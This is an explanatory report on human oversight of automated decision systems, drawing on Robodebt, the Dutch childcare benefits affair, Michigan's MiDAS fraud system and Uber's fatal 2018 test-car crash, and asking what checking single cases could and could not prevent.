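Until Robodebt, compliance officers checked income discrepancies before raising a debt, according to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, requiring the employer to supply details. Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three years of tax data, with as little staff involvement as possible. People had to account for pay from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep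 payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would reply online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to use averaged incomes for most people.

Later accounts differ on how much human checking remained. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who summarised the commission's key message as "there should have been a human in the loop". AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding of "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", but that finding covers only the Online Compliance Intervention, the version of the scheme that began in 2016.

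Services Australia, the agency that now runs welfare payments, lists four versions of the Robodebt scheme. In the first, in 2015, staff handled cases manually but still relied on tax data to raise a debt if a person didn't reply. Staff were more involved in the third and fourth versions than in the second, the Online Compliance Intervention, according to BTW Media.

So the commission's finding doesn't describe the whole scheme, and staff were more involved in the other three versions. But the department kept raising debts from averaged income alone until late 2019. More staff involvement did little to help people whose debts came from averaging, because the rule itself was wrong.

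Some officials knew about the problem from the start. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month didn't mention averaging, and falsely said the department wouldn't change how it assessed income. The government expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The commission criticised how far public servants would go to please ministers who wanted savings.

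The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent complaints investigator, in 2017. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The Commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, and referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions weren't admissible in a criminal trial.

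The Ombudsman could have stopped Robodebt from spreading, but concluded in April 2017 that it was operating consistently with the law. InDaily's *Robodebt officials 'co-wrote' Ombudsman's report* (2022) reports that one official had called the Ombudsman's request for feedback "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that a barrister told a conference in July 2017 that averaging was unlawful. The government abandoned averaging only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process didn't comply with the law.

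By then the department had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The government settled a class action in 2020, cancelled the debts and repaid the money.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called for a clear route to review, plain explanations, published rules and algorithms that outside experts could examine, and a body to monitor and audit automated systems. It also told the agency to consult frontline staff when designing programmes and respond to their feedback. It did not recommend that a person check every automated decision. Sun's summary has some basis, since iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission said a trustworthy system needs "human agency at its centre". But most of the measures the commission called for would help people question the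 system as a whole, which a reviewer of single cases can rarely do.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, parents can claim an allowance towards childcare and pay part of the cost themselves. From 2012, according to NL Times (2020), the tax authorities treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share. Officials stopped the allowance without giving reasons and reclaimed what they had already paid. Suppose a family received €12,000 and paid €400 too little of its own share. It could have to repay all €12,000, whereas a proportionate penalty might have been a few hundred euros.

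In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, often described as an algorithm scandal, a risk model selected applications for staff to examine by hand, so the design included human review. The Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate, cites an analysis from April 2022 which found that one of the model's indicators had a discriminatory effect. The people it selected were often single, on a low income and without Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authorities €2.75 million in 2021 for using nationality unlawfully, including in the risk model.

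It is less clear how much harm the model did by itself. Officials used its scores mainly to choose files for inspection, but also for other purposes, including joint work with other organisations. In 2023 the accountancy firm PwC concluded that this joint work had not directly led to allowances being corrected or stopped. That finding doesn't rule out harm from the model's main use. If two families made the same mistake and the model picked only one for inspection, only that family risked losing its allowance.

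Being selected by the model was so damaging because of the law and the officials who applied it. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht*, the report of a 2024 parliamentary inquiry, first attributes the harm to wrong choices in designing, introducing, carrying out and amending legislation, and then concludes that officials treated people who had made a small mistake as fraudsters. An unbiased model would have spread this treatment more evenly, but parents would still have faced ruinous demands over minor errors.

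Officials worked under political pressure to find fraud. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports the inquiry's view that MPs and the press had created hype about fraud. An earlier committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part in the wrong done to parents, according to DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). Parents were powerless even though many people with authority had looked at their cases or the policy behind them.

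Journalists and a few persistent MPs revealed that the tax authorities had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. The government resigned in January 2021 and offered each affected parent at least €30,000.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The system could also impose penalties of up to four times the amount in dispute. The state collected the money from wages and tax refunds, according to Government Technology.

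After a congressman asked for an inquiry, the state reviewed 22,427 of the automatic decisions and found no fraud in 20,965 of them (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*.

Staff had taken some part in about 28,000 other cases that the computer had identified. These cases are rare but imperfect evidence of what human involvement achieved. The agency had reviewed 14,454 of them by May 2017 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

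A fall in the error rate from 93% to 47.5% could mean that staff were very good at catching errors, or that they caught none. If 93 of every 100 cases the computer sent to staff were wrong, and staff upheld all seven correct ones, they must have rejected about 87 of the wrong ones to reach 47.5%. But if the computer sent them more reliable cases, of which only 47.5% were wrong, they could have approved everything. The agency's figures can't show which happened, because they cover only the accusations that staff upheld.

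In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter of a year and concluded that the person had worked while claiming benefits. This is essentially the mistake behind Robodebt, and here it remained in cases that staff had handled. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Another 15% of reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and got new information, which a phone call before the accusation might have provided.

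The agency reversed cases that relied on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some people whose cases were reversed may have broken the rules, but the state couldn't show it.

The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. A settlement that a federal judge approved in January 2017 also required it to stop collecting money until staff had reviewed each case, according to the Associated Press (2017). WKAR (2017) reports that by August 2017 the agency had reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 cases and was refunding $20.8 million. The state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

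None of the people in those 62,000 cases had appealed. A right to human review on request had therefore corrected none of the roughly 44,000 wrong or unsupported accusations among them. The state found these only by reopening the files itself.

Staff now have to review every accusation of fraud. But in 2021 a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that people were still calling him every day with problems like the earlier ones. These calls don't show how common the errors were, but they are a reason to measure the results of staff review.

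### The Uber test car in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the seconds before the crash.

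| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | First detects Herzberg, and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but suppresses braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
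| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The software switched between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for this.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which was probably enough. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help even an attentive operator. The operator was streaming a television show and spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down.

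Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Supervisors could watch video of the operators but rarely did. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB says research consistently finds that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and worse when failures are rare, as Bainbridge warned in 1983.

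Volvo had also fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off while its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system might have been better at emergency braking than the person Uber relied on.

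The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which settled with the family, according to Streetsblog San Francisco's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case closely resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although the operator deserves some of the blame for watching television at the wheel.

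Uber brought back the second operator, installed cameras that alert a supervisor when the driver looks away, and kept Volvo's braking system on. It also changed its software to account for people crossing the road anywhere.

### Checking a case and questioning the system

Each failure included some harm that a careful person could have prevented one case at a time, and a fault that would have remained.

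| | What checking each case could have prevented | What needed a challenge to the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | False debts, where staff could get real fortnightly pay | Using averages as proof of a debt |
| Dutch benefits | Fraud accusations over small mistakes, if the rules allowed leniency | Harsh repayment rules and discriminatory selection |
| Michigan | Accusations that new information from the claimant would have disproved | Using quarterly averages as proof of fraud |
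| Uber | This crash, if the operator had been watching | Suppressed braking, no provision for jaywalkers, and a lone operator |

Proper case review would have helped most in Robodebt and Michigan, where the missing facts were often on a payslip. But it would also have ended Robodebt as the government had planned it, because the expected savings depended on skipping that review. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, the first 866,857 reviews would have taken staff about 43 years.

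A reviewer who only checked the arithmetic would have found no error, because the software divided by 26 correctly. To protect people, the reviewer had to be free to reject an average as evidence.

Anyone who is meant to stop a bad system needs more than the ability to question it. They also need independence from those who benefit from it, and access to documents that those people might prefer to keep private. Lawyers questioned Robodebt before it began, but officials kept their advice out of the Cabinet proposal. The Ombudsman had the right remit, but the people under investigation gave it misleading information. At Uber, the head of operations was also the safety manager, so the same person was responsible for running the tests and for deciding whether they were too dangerous.

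### The limits of evidence from disasters

No public inquiry is held when a reviewer prevents a disaster, so these cases can't show how often human oversight fails or whether it does more good than harm overall. For example, hotline staff in Allegheny County made up for wrong risk scores, and this is known only because researchers studied the fault.

The cases also can't show how well a better arrangement would have worked, because they have no comparison group. Even in Michigan, the cases handled by staff may have differed from the automatic ones in ways unrelated to staff involvement.

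Warnings also look clearer afterwards. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the test car. Few people would have predicted a pedestrian's death from that record. The 2014 legal advice on Robodebt, however, identified the actual problem in advance.

In two of the cases, the main fault was also unusually simple. It is easy to see why averaging income is unfair to a person with irregular work. A model that slightly overrates the risk of people with career breaks, like the one at Dana's lender, makes a mistake that is much harder to notice or explain. These cases may therefore make system-level review look easier than it would be for modern AI.

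### Influence on later rules and guidance

The inquiries have had their clearest effects in the countries where the failures happened. Australia's government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. But it promised only to consider a legal framework and an auditing body for automation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission said in 2026 that the government had carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

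The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the federal road safety regulator require companies to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary, before testing self-driving cars. It also recommended that the regulator check whether these companies monitor their operators adequately.

The EDPS organises much of its 2025 briefing around mistaken assumptions about oversight, and illustrates them with other failures. One assumption is that people in an oversight role have the authority to act. The EDPS's example is the algorithm that awarded British exam grades in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The exams regulator had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.
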